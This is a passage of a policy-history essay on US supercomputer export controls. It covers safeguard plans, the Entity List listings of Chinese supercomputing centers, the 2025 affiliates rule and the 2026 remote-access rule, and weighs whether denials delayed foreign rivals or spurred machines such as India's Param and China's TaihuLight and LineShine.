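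The objections about cooperation and tampering apply to safeguard plans too. Under the standard safeguard plan, security staff at the buyer's site vet users and keep the logs. If the buyer wants to break the rules, the people who would have to report it may be its own employees. The strictest conditions of 1996 addressed this by restricting the operating system's source code to the manufacturer and stationing the manufacturer's representatives at the computer. These measures suited a Cray running Cray's own software, but they would have been nearly useless on a cluster running Linux, whose source code anyone could read and change.

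Military secrecy also made monitoring difficult. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a Cray intended for an Israeli site that was closed to American personnel. A government committee on nuclear exports voted against the sale because, in the words of a Cray official, the machine "was going into a black hole". The vote was consistent with the logic of a safeguard plan, which relies on inspectors being admitted to the site. After the policy changed in late 1995, computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan, and officials could approve the sale even though no American would be able to visit the machine.

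Close checking could also push users toward equipment that nobody monitored. Dasgupta recalled that two centers of the Indian space agency once ordered similar workstations, one for mapping and the other for structural analysis. The similar orders, more than any monitoring of the computers, prompted an American team to come and demand to see both machines and the work on them. The agency then replaced its workstations with ordinary servers and desktop computers outside the controls.

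There appears to be no public case of inspectors using a safeguard plan's logs or program checks to catch someone running forbidden work on a licensed supercomputer. There is also no documented case of inspectors missing such work by a buyer under a plan. Perhaps buyers kept their promises, especially at closely supervised sites such as the weather center. But violations would be hard to find, and governments might keep secret any they found. The best-known diversions of the 1990s, to the Russian laboratories and to Changsha, involved computers sold without a license, so no safeguard plan covered them.

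### How often the plans are used

The system that produced this requirement has ended, but in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still required a signed safeguard plan with any license application to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. The requirement also covered parts for upgrading computers already in those countries, and transfers within them.

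Few buyers seem to have signed plans even when the controls were stricter. A notice in the Federal Register (1998) estimated that about 30 respondents a year kept the safeguard records, spending 92 hours in total, or about three hours each. The government described these as normal business records, so the estimate presumably left out the work of guards and supervisors. Even so, three hours a year seems too little for staff who actively reviewed programs and logs.

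The only figures for the following decade are indirect. Exporters had to report each licensed shipment of a computer above 190,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. In December 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that 5 respondents a year filed these reports. Its total of 6 hours, at 15 minutes per report, implies about 24 reports. Six months later, the Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* gave 140 respondents for the same forms. The lower estimate is more plausible, because GAO found that the department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions between 2002 and early 2006.

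If the 2006 threshold had applied throughout those years, only one of the 29 would have needed a license and the safeguard plan that came with it. The government's 2026 list of approved paperwork, in the eCFR, still includes the records for these plans. It does not include the number of buyers who keep them, and there appears to be no public count of the plans now in force.

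## The Entity List and China's supercomputing centers

To control exports to China's leading supercomputing centers, the United States has relied more on the Entity List than on safeguard plans. Exporters need a license to supply the foreign organizations on the list. The Commerce Department created it in February 1997 because of nuclear proliferation. In 1996, exporters had no such public warning about particular buyers. The department later widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy.

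### How a listing works

The End-User Review Committee decides which organizations are on the Entity List. Its members are officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add an organization, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a name on the list. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the legal standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organization has taken part in harmful activities, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

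Each entry states which items need a license and how officials will judge applications. For the supercomputing organizations, the requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Under "case-by-case review", officials consider each sale on its merits, while under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. The license requirement applies whether the listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, so the organization cannot lawfully avoid it by having a trading company buy the item.

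The regulations also cover foreign-made products with a significant share of American content and some that are the direct product of American technology or software, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019). The government has extended this coverage further for certain entries. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built Tianhe-1A, had such an entry by April 2026, according to *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026), a compilation of official data.

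Officials applying a threshold look first at a product's speed, but a listing applies regardless of speed. An American company needs a license to send a listed center one slow processor for an office computer or ten thousand of the fastest server chips. An unlisted university next door can buy the same processors without a license unless another rule covers them. Because a listing covers every chip, board and cable, it closes the gap that clusters had opened in the thresholds.

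The government gives no advance notice of a listing. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that an organization with a warning could stock up on American goods, change its address or set up new aliases. Shipments already on their way when a listing takes effect may still go through.

### The supercomputing listings

The table gives the government's published reasons for three rounds of listings. The 2019 details come from BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019).

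| Date | Organizations | Stated reason | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT used American parts to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which officials believed served "nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon, a computer maker | It had publicly acknowledged military users and uses of its computers | Presumption of denial |
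| June 2019 | Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | A research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned it, and its mission was to support military modernization | Presumption of denial |
| June 2019 | Higon and two chip companies in Chengdu | Sugon owned most of Higon, which held stakes in the other two | Presumption of denial |
| April 2021 | National centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; the chip designers Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | They bought American items for activities supporting China's military, its modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |

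The reason given in 2015 was the most specific, because it connected two named machines to one kind of work, but the government did not publish its evidence. The 2015 round was also the only one with case-by-case review, so the government could approve a sale with conditions, as under a safeguard plan. The same rule listed seven people and companies in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates for supporting the Haqqani Network, a terrorist organization, and all seven faced a presumption of denial.

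The best-known license refusal involved Intel. Burt (2015), in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*, reported that the Commerce Department told Intel in 2014 that it needed a license to keep selling its Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for the two Tianhe machines. Intel applied, and officials refused. The news came out in April 2015, two months after the listing, which extended the license requirement to all other suppliers, including Nvidia. Tianhe-2 had led the TOP500 ranking since June 2013, and its operators were counting on new Intel chips for an upgrade to more than 110 petaflops (110,000 teraflops). Burt thought the operators might use Chinese chips instead.

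In 2019 the reasons for listing shifted from what a machine was used for to which organizations were behind it. BIS listed Higon and the two Chengdu companies because their ties to Sugon created a risk, and did not accuse them of any military work of their own. It also described Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three organizations leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform at least 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second. Speed still seems to have influenced whom the committee chose to list, even though it no longer determined which products needed a license.

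The listings also affected chip design. Higon had set up two ventures with the American chipmaker AMD, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019), and one of the Chengdu companies designed x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make. American companies also need a license to transfer technology to a listed organization, so the listing could interrupt the transfer of design knowledge as well as the sale of finished chips. The Jiangnan institute needed that knowledge less because it had already designed the main chips of Sunway TaihuLight, then the third-fastest computer in the world.

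In the 2021 round, the government gave one reason for listing all seven organizations, and the "and/or" in it makes it impossible to tell which of them had done what, such as whether officials linked the Shenzhen center to nuclear weapons or only to some military customer. The Record's *US adds seven Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, as saying that supercomputing was vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Her statement explains why the government worried about supercomputers, but not why it chose these four centers.

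### What counts as one user

A national supercomputing center uses American parts and also sells or lends computing time to many other organizations. The Tianjin center has more than 6,000 clients, as Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. They come from universities, industry and the defense sector, according to eSecurityPlanet's *Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China’s Tianjin Supercomputing Hub*. SlashGear's *Alleged Supercomputer Hack Could Be The Biggest Breach In China's History* names NUDT and COMAC, the maker of the C919 airliner, as two of them.

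The hacker is offering allegedly classified defense documents and missile schematics from the center. If genuine, they would support the American view that the military used the Tianjin machines, but would not by themselves confirm the claim about nuclear weapons.

When an institution has both academic and military clients, a listing lets the government decide how to treat it, instead of leaving that decision to exporters as in 1996. The government can draw on classified intelligence that exporters would not see. But a listing covers the whole institution, so a refusal to sell processors to the Tianjin center affects its academic clients as much as its military ones. A listing also does not extend to the center's clients. A missile designer with an account at Tianjin can still buy American servers for its own building if it is not on the list itself and the exporter does not know about its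 work.

After its 2015 listing, NUDT kept buying American goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not in its entry. BIS added the alias and the addresses in 2019 and changed the university's review policy to a presumption of denial. The entry, which originally had one name and one address, had four aliases and eight addresses by April 2026.

Listing organizations by name can also affect the wrong one. In the 2015 rule, the committee removed SATCO GmbH of Bremen, which it had listed in 2013 as part of a smuggling network. An unrelated company with the same name had complained that the listing was harming its business, and officials found that no company of that name was legally established in Bremen.

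The third difficulty is remote access. A listed institute might rent time on American chips in an unlisted Malaysian data center. The data center buys and receives the chips, which never reach the institute. Japan's "no access" clause of the 1980s addressed the same problem.

The government addressed remote use in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that an exporter needs a license for advanced computing chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent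 is based in one of these countries.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American rules use for AI chips. Linked data centers count together. The rule also applies if the chips' owner later starts serving such customers, even if that owner took no part in the original export.

This rule does not depend on the Entity List, because it identifies users by headquarters instead of by name. A data center can find out where a corporate customer is based more easily than what the customer is calculating. The rule also brings back a threshold, so a customer can stay outside the rule by renting less than the limit. Morrison Foerster called some of the government's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, which suggests that the older rules had not clearly settled the matter.

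### The affiliates rule

Until September 2025, a listing covered an organization's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new company and buy through it until the committee listed that one too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) said that the old standard could encourage such schemes and that it forced officials to keep publishing new rules in response.

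The new rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organizations. If a company had several listed owners, exporters had to add their stakes together. In one of the government's examples, listed company A owns 35 percent of company C and listed company B owns 15 percent. C is covered because the total is 50 percent, and it faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of company D, D is also covered, even though A and B's combined economic stake in D is only 25 percent.

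Sugon owned most of Higon, and Higon owned most of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, so under the rule, listing Sugon in 2019 would have covered both automatically. BIS described Higon's stake in the other Chengdu company only as "substantial". If that stake was below 50 percent, the committee would still have had to list the company separately.

The rule would not have covered NUDT's alias, because the alias was a false name and not a subsidiary. It would have covered a new national supercomputing center only if listed organizations owned at least half of it. Mondaq's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls With New 50 Percent Rule* notes that the rule also excluded American companies owned by listed organizations.

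Exporters could no longer rely on searching the government's list. They had to find out who owned each customer and were liable even for honest mistakes. If an exporter knew that a listed organization held a stake in a customer but could not establish how large the stake was, it had to resolve the question, obtain a license or find an exception before shipping. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* called the duty to investigate "eye-popping". BIS expected the main change to produce only 170 more license applications a year, but that figure leaves out the many investigations in which exporters would find they did not need a license.

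BIS replied that companies already did this work, because the Treasury used the same 50 percent test for its financial sanctions. That answer is fair for a large manufacturer with a compliance department, but less convincing for a small distributor selling to privately held Chinese companies, whose owners may be hard to identify.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS (2025) suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the US-China truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 American organizations by two months.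 As of December 2026, the older standard therefore still applies, and Sugon's listing does not cover a separate subsidiary unless the committee has named it.

### Precise, but late and porous

Supporters of listing can argue that it avoids the failures of the earlier controls. NUDT's entry, unlike the speed limits, did not have to be revised when Intel released a better chip. A listing also harms American exports much less than a low threshold does, because a company can still sell the same processor to millions of other customers without a license. And although Silicon Graphics claimed in 1997 that it had not recognized its customer, an exporter who sells to a listed name cannot make that claim.

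The first objection is that listings come late. The government listed NUDT more than four years after its Tianhe-1A topped the TOP500 ranking. It did not list the Wuxi center, which houses TaihuLight, until 2021, two years after it listed the institute that designed the machine's chips. Before 2022, a center could buy most ordinary chips freely until the committee listed it. Since then, a separate rule has restricted parts for large supercomputers in China whether or not the owner is listed.

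A late listing can still do some good by blocking spare parts and upgrades, as when Intel was refused a license. The legal standard does not explain the delays, since the committee may list an organization for a significant risk alone. It could have acted once a military university had built the world's fastest machine from American chips, if it considered that enough evidence of such a risk.

Politics can also delay a listing after the committee approves it. Stan (2026) points out in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the committee's approval normally leads to a listing. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, the committee approved the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025. By June 2026 the administration had not published the names,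 because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported that BIS removed one Chinese organization in November 2025, around the time it suspended the affiliates rule.

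The pause also did harm outside computing. In a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026), a source said that companies the government had flagged but not listed had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. A defender of the administration could answer that the truce was worth more than the listings. Even so, the pause weakens the claim that a list of names stays useful longer than a performance threshold. Faster chips do not make the list obsolete, but the government has to keep updating it and can stop for reasons unrelated to the buyers.

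The aliases support the second objection, that listings can be evaded. NUDT bought goods under another name for some part of the four years after its first listing, and nobody has published how much it received. CSIS notes that frequent updates used to catch companies that had changed their names, so the problem grows when updates stop. But six of the seven American export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 arose from Entity List violations, so the government does punish some evasion, though these actions don't show what share it catches.

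The third objection concerns open science. *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022), Iowa State University's guide for its staff, includes the Guangzhou center, whose official address is on the campus of Sun Yat-sen University. The entry for the Zhengzhou center includes a room in a university institute for drug research. An American scientist needs a license to send equipment or controlled technology to either center for a joint project, even if the project is about the climate or new medicines.

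The government can reply that a listing restricts exports, not contact between scientists, and that it can license harmless projects. That reply was stronger in 2015, when Guangzhou's entry provided for case-by-case review, than it is for Zhengzhou, where even a medical project faces a presumption of denial. Officials have a reason for the stricter policy, since a center can later use a processor approved for drug research for other work.

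## Whether denial delayed rivals or spurred them to build their own machines

When the United States refuses to sell a supercomputer, or puts the center that wants one on a list of restricted buyers, the buyer can go without, find another seller or build its own. Supporters of the controls argue that refusals hold rivals back, while critics argue that they create competitors. Both arguments depend on what would have happened if the sale had gone ahead, which nobody can observe.

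The delay claim is that a country that cannot buy American computers gets its computing power later, at greater cost or in a less usable form than if it could. The stimulus claim is that the refusal creates a domestic industry that would not otherwise exist. Both can be true, because a country might lose five years and still end up with engineers and factories that it would never have paid for if it could have bought from Cray.

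A control that spurs a rival to build its own computer industry backfires only if the rival eventually has more computing power than it would have had as a customer, or if the new industry supplies other countries that the controls were meant to restrict. *Building on the Basics* considered it useful to make acquiring technology slower, more expensive and less certain for adversaries than for Americans, even if the adversaries eventually got it.

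Several kinds of indirect evidence help show whether denial delayed rivals or spurred them to build their own machines. If a government funded a project before the refusal, the refusal cannot have prompted it. The gap between the domestic machine and the one withheld gives a rough measure of the delay. If users return to American machines as soon as they can buy them, the domestic industry probably depended on the refusal. The most useful comparison is between projects in the same country that needed the withheld parts and those that did not.

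### France and the Soviet Union

In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license the sale of a Control Data 6600, the fastest computer of its day, to the French Atomic Energy Commission, because it opposed an independent French nuclear force. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to create a national computer industry, and backed a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). The plan was motivated partly by the refusal and partly by the American company General Electric having taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964.

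The plan created CII, which might not otherwise have existed, but CII did not build a substitute for the 6600. It concentrated on mid-sized computers, and one of its first models was an American design made under license. In 1976 it merged with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, too soon for the plan to have helped much. The refusal may have delayed the bomb's designers, but by no more than a few years.

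The Soviet Union did not need to be refused Western computers to start building its own. *Building on the Basics* recounts that one Moscow institute led Soviet work on fast machines from the early 1950s until the end of the Soviet era. Soviet factories could not make individual processors as fast as Western ones, so from the early 1960s engineers tried to compensate by combining many slower ones. They explored an unusually wide range of parallel designs but produced few machines that Soviet users could put to work.

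The most powerful Soviet supercomputer to enter series production was the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, whose ten processors together reached 94 Mflops. The Cray-1, about ten years older, had a peak of 160 Mflops with one processor. This gap is good evidence of a long delay, but it doesn't show how much the export controls contributed. The Soviet chip industry was weak for many reasons, and CoCom's restrictions on chip-making equipment were only one of them.

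Most of these projects collapsed with the Soviet Union. The Moscow institute made four units of a newer machine in the early 1990s and then stopped because nobody could pay for more. Buyers preferred imported workstations, and the head of the Elbrus program went to work under contract for Sun Microsystems. This is consistent with the claim that denial spurred the Soviets to build their own machines, since the industry lost its customers once they could buy Western ones. But the armed forces, the aerospace industry and the geophysicists who had bought Soviet supercomputers had also run out of money, which alone may explain why the projects collapsed.

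### India's Param

Indian engineers built a four-processor machine from Intel chips in 1986, but their serious work on parallel computers began in the late 1980s, during and after the long dispute over the weather center's Cray. *Building on the Basics* attributes the effort to the high price of foreign supercomputers and the conditions that came with them.

India's government-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) introduced its Param computer in October 1991. The first version used transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links for exchanging data. The Param 8600 of 1992 added Intel's i860 chips and had a theoretical peak of 1.5 Gflops (billion floating-point operations per second) with 64 of them and a reported peak of 6 Gflops with 256 processors. India had no factories that could make such chips, but it could buy them because American policy withheld finished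 supercomputers while leaving the parts on general sale.

Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, reposted a summary of a Washington Post story that said American policy had led India to build the Param. The story focused on the second Cray, intended for Bangalore. India abandoned that purchase in December 1992, fourteen months after C-DAC introduced the Param, so the failed sale cannot have prompted the project. The earlier dispute over the weather center's Cray fits the dates better.

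By March 1993 the Param had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. It cost about $350,000, while most Crays cost millions. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the episode "a horror story" for American business and nonproliferation. India could use its own machines for nuclear work without restriction, and could sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Cray's Washington office said the government had essentially created a competitor for the company.

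Gary Milhollin, who considered the policy vindicated, compared the Param to a pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle. He argued that a country's ability to make a Param was no reason to sell it a Cray. His argument depends on the Param being much less useful than a Cray.

The evidence from 1996 mostly supports him on that point. Martin and Raghuram report that India's main nuclear research center developed its own supercomputer because the United States had barred nuclear work on the weather center's Cray. But the head of the nuclear center's computer division said the center had long planned to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, since its own machines would need modification to run them. An engineer who had helped move the weather center's forecasting program to a Param said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since joined Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray.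 Vijay Bhatkar, the director of C-DAC, which made the Param, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the Param had still met the benchmarks.

C-DAC had sold 30 Params by then. Only four went abroad, according to Martin and Raghuram, although the 1993 account implies at least five foreign buyers. Either way, the Param had not become a large rival to Cray or a major source of supercomputers for countries under American controls.

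Cray's return to the Indian market provided some of the best support for the claim that denial spurred rivals to build their own machines. People inside the Indian industry believed that American sales could harm it more than refusals had. Bhatkar objected to letting the Americans back in and accused them of wanting to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. C-DAC had already lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own designs once they had Crays, and that Washington would then refuse them the newest models.

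### China's move to its own chips

For many years, restrictions on computer sales to China did little to stimulate supercomputer development there. Such restrictions can give a government a motive to build its own industry, but it must also be willing and able to pay for it. Engineers in Changsha began work on an equivalent of the Cray-1 in 1978. Their Galaxy-1, rated at 100 million instructions per second, passed its official tests in 1983, and the 400-Mflops Galaxy-2 passed in 1992. *Building on the Basics* explains that the government concentrated its money on products that Chinese companies could sell abroad and imported the technology they could not make. Supercomputers fitted neither category, because Chinese ones were uncompetitive and foreign ones were restricted, so they received only piecemeal support.

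By 2010 China had the money to build supercomputers, and its engineers could buy fast American chips. NUDT, the military university in Changsha that had built the Galaxy machines, used American processors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The table shows how the sources of the chips changed.

| Machine | First result or announcement | Theoretical peak (petaflops) | Main processors | Timing relative to the listings |
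|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 4.7 | Intel and Nvidia | Before any of them |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 54.9 | Intel | Before any of them |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 125.4 | Chinese SW26010 | 16 months after NUDT's listing |
| Tianhe-2A | September 2017 | 95.0 | Intel, with Chinese Matrix-2000 accelerators | Two and a half years after NUDT's listing |
| Sunway OceanLight | March 2021 | 1,300 | Successor to the SW26010 | One month before its center's listing |
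| Tianhe-3 | March 2021 | 1,700 | Chinese Phytium processors and Matrix accelerators | One month before Phytium's listing |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,736 | Chinese LX2 | Five years after its center's listing |

The Tianhe-2 upgrade shows most directly what a refusal changed. NUDT had planned to install a new generation of Intel accelerators, chips that take over the heaviest arithmetic from a computer's main processors. In July 2015, a few months after the listing, the machine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, announced that it would instead get a Chinese accelerator in 2016. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* presented this as confirmation that the ban would only speed up Chinese chip design. However, the upgrade was already behind schedule, and it was still going to keep the old machine's Intel Xeons as host processors.

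Feldman (2017) reported in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* that the work was still under way in September 2017, at least nine months after Lu's revised date. The new peak was also about 14 percent below the 110 petaflops that the operators had hoped to reach with Intel's chips. For this machine, the refusal delayed the upgrade and made it somewhat slower than planned.

The refusal probably did not create the accelerator. Lu's 2015 presentation already included the chip's expected speed of about 2.4 teraflops. In HPCwire (2017), the computer scientist Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 ranking, wrote that the finished product delivered most of what Lu had presented. Engineers could hardly have produced such a detailed design in the few months after the listing, although the Commerce Department had warned Intel in 2014. The refusal more likely gave an existing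 project a guaranteed customer. NUDT then kept developing the chip and used a later version in Tianhe-3, so the effect outlasted the original shortage.

The 2015 listing contributed even less to TaihuLight. TOP500's *Highlights* (2016) gives its Linpack speed as 93 petaflops and describes its 40,960 processors as designed and built entirely in China. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) quotes Dongarra crediting the design to the Shanghai High Performance IC Design Center, though other accounts credit the Jiangnan institute. The sixteen months after the listing were too short to design such a chip, manufacture it in these numbers and assemble the machine. An earlier Sunway supercomputer, in Jinan, had run on Chinese-designed processors since 2011.

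The refusal could still have increased funding for China's own machines. *Is Chinese 100-Petaflopper Around the Corner?* (Trader, 2016) says that China could spend the money from the canceled Intel deal on its own program, and that it announced plans for two 100-petaflop machines within six months of news of the blacklist. However much the listing contributed to those plans, it did not delay China as a whole by much. TaihuLight passed the speed planned for Tianhe-2 while the engineers in Guangzhou were still waiting for their new accelerators.

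TaihuLight performed poorly on problems that require a computer to move a lot of data for each calculation. On HPCG, a test that solves sparse equations of this kind, it achieved only 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak, while Fugaku, a Japanese machine that led the ranking a few years later, achieved 2.8 percent. Comparing only Linpack speeds therefore understates the performance TaihuLight's users gave up.

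### Three routes to exascale

China's plans for exascale computers come closest to a fair test of whether denial delayed rivals or spurred them to build their own machines, because the government backed three designs at once and only one depended heavily on American technology. *Prototypes of Chinas Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities* (Feldman, 2018) reported that the Sunway and Tianhe-3 prototypes were running by August 2018 and that neither seemed to use x86 processors. The third prototype, Sugon's, used x86 technology that AMD had licensed to a Chinese venture. TOP500 warned at the time that the United States could end that arrangement on security grounds.

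All three prototypes existed before the 2019 and 2021 listings, so those listings cannot have started the program. Qian Depei, a computer scientist at Beihang University who described the plans publicly, said China wanted the technology to be "self-controllable". The 2015 refusal may have strengthened that aim, but work on Chinese chips had already begun.

The United States listed Sugon and its chip affiliates in June 2019. The two other designs, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, reached exascale anyway. The Next Platform's *China Has Already Reached Exascale* (2021) reported, citing one anonymous source, that both had completed Linpack runs in March 2021. OceanLight sustained 1.05 exaflops. David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program later put Tianhe-3 at 1.3 exaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics. China had hoped to finish at least one machine in 2020, so the two were only slightly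 late, and they still preceded the first American exascale computer.

Sugon's machine at the national center in Shenzhen was supposed to reach two exaflops in 2022. Kahaner said in 2021 that it would probably be late because Sugon had to replace the AMD-based processor and could not do so quickly. Shenzhen got a machine of about that speed in 2026, from a different builder and with different chips.

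This suggests that the 2019 listing delayed the Shenzhen center by about four years, while designs that did not need American processors had no comparable delay. A comparison of only three projects cannot rule out other causes. Sugon might have fallen behind for commercial or technical reasons, and its rivals had more experience with their own processors. Still, the pattern supports the claim that denial delayed buyers that depended on American chips. It also shows that the delay was limited, because the government had protected itself by paying for alternatives.

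Higon, Sugon's listed chip affiliate, also survived. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) found Higon's 56-core processors in a China Telecom system that joined the TOP500 in November 2026. No machine with Higon chips had entered the ranking since November 2018, seven months before the company was listed.

### LineShine

The Shenzhen center's computer is called LineShine. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) dates the start of hardware development to 2023, two years after the United States listed the center. Unlike TaihuLight, LineShine could therefore be a response to a listing. But its designers already had long experience. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* identifies the chief designer as Lu Yutong, who had announced the Chinese accelerator for Tianhe-2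 in 2015.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's Linpack speed as 2.198 exaflops. That was over 20 percent faster than the previous leader, the American nuclear weapons computer El Capitan, and made LineShine the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017. It also came first on the HPCG benchmark, where TaihuLight had done badly. LineShine uses about 17 percent more electricity than El Capitan for each Linpack calculation, a modest penalty. Nobody seems to have published what it cost to build, so the financial side of the delay claim remains open.

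Unlike most of the Soviet parallel machines, LineShine has also been used by scientists. Research teams submitted 14 LineShine projects for the Gordon Bell prizes, the leading awards for scientific supercomputing, and six became finalists. One forecasting system ran on 12 million of LineShine's processor cores at about two thirds of ideal efficiency.

LineShine's network, operating system and processor design are Chinese, but the processor uses an instruction set that, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*, the designers licensed from Arm, a British company. Dongarra could not say who made the chips or by what process. The Next Web mentions reports that link the chip work to Huawei, but LineShine's designers have not named the manufacturer. If a foreign factory made the chips, or a Chinese factory relied on imported equipment, the project would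 still be exposed to export controls at an earlier stage of production.

Analysts disagree about what the result means for the controls. Jon Peddie Research wrote that LineShine proves the controls did not stop China's supercomputing ambitions. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said China was hoping people would "ignore the details". According to Reuters, most of the large American cloud companies do not enter their AI machines in the ranking, and Goodrich said LineShine would not make the top five if they did. LineShine also contains no advanced AI chips and came only fourth on a test closer to AI work.

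Each is right about a different kind of computing. Goodrich's point matters for AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance they could document and China had 15 percent. But the 2015 listing concerned nuclear weapons work, which relies on the precise 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack measures. In that kind of computing, China now has a faster publicly ranked machine than the American weapons laboratories. It is uncertain whether China would have had one sooner if it had still been able to buy from Intel. It might have bought a faster machine in 2016, but it would have had less reason to pay for the chips it relied on later.

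### The machines missing from the rankings

Listings also seem to have made Chinese supercomputers harder to follow. Chinese centers used to enter their machines in the TOP500 eagerly. Dongarra recalled that a place in the top ten was "a trophy", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. In 2019 two centers provisionally submitted results of about 260 and 315 petaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics. Either would have beaten the American machine Summit, which then led the list at 148.6 petaflops. The centers withdrew both entries before publication, and the operators of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 never entered theirs.

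Reuters says Chinese centers stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 list in 2023, so they appear to have held back their largest machines first and smaller ones later. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported only that China was known to have several exascale-class systems and no longer took part in the list.

Dongarra thought geopolitical tension was the likely reason. The listings gave centers a more specific motive, because publishing a machine's details shows American officials which chip designers to list next. The 2021 round included the companies behind the Sunway and Phytium processors. The Next Platform suggested that China preferred to leak news of its lead rather than publish figures that a new American machine might soon beat. The dates do not show which explanation is right, since both exascale runs took place before the April 2021 listing but well after those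 of 2015 and 2019.

The silence made it harder to set a threshold. *Building on the Basics* proposes a method that requires officials to know the speed of the fastest computer in each country of concern, and officials had used the TOP500 when they chose the 2006 limit. At the end of 2021 the fastest Chinese machine on the list was still TaihuLight, at 93 petaflops, although OceanLight had reportedly run eleven times as fast. Intelligence agencies may have had better information, but auditors, legislators and outside researchers had to rely on leaks and on scientific papers that happened to mention the hardware.

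According to Asia Times, Kahaner suggested that Washington consider loosening its sanctions on the Wuxi center in the hope of a "deeper glimpse" of Chinese supercomputing. But the center could have taken the American goods and still published nothing. China later returned to the ranking with LineShine, apparently without Washington easing its listing of the Shenzhen center. Addison Snell of Intersect360 Research, which studies the supercomputer market, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's wish for recognition, though not by the machine's speed.

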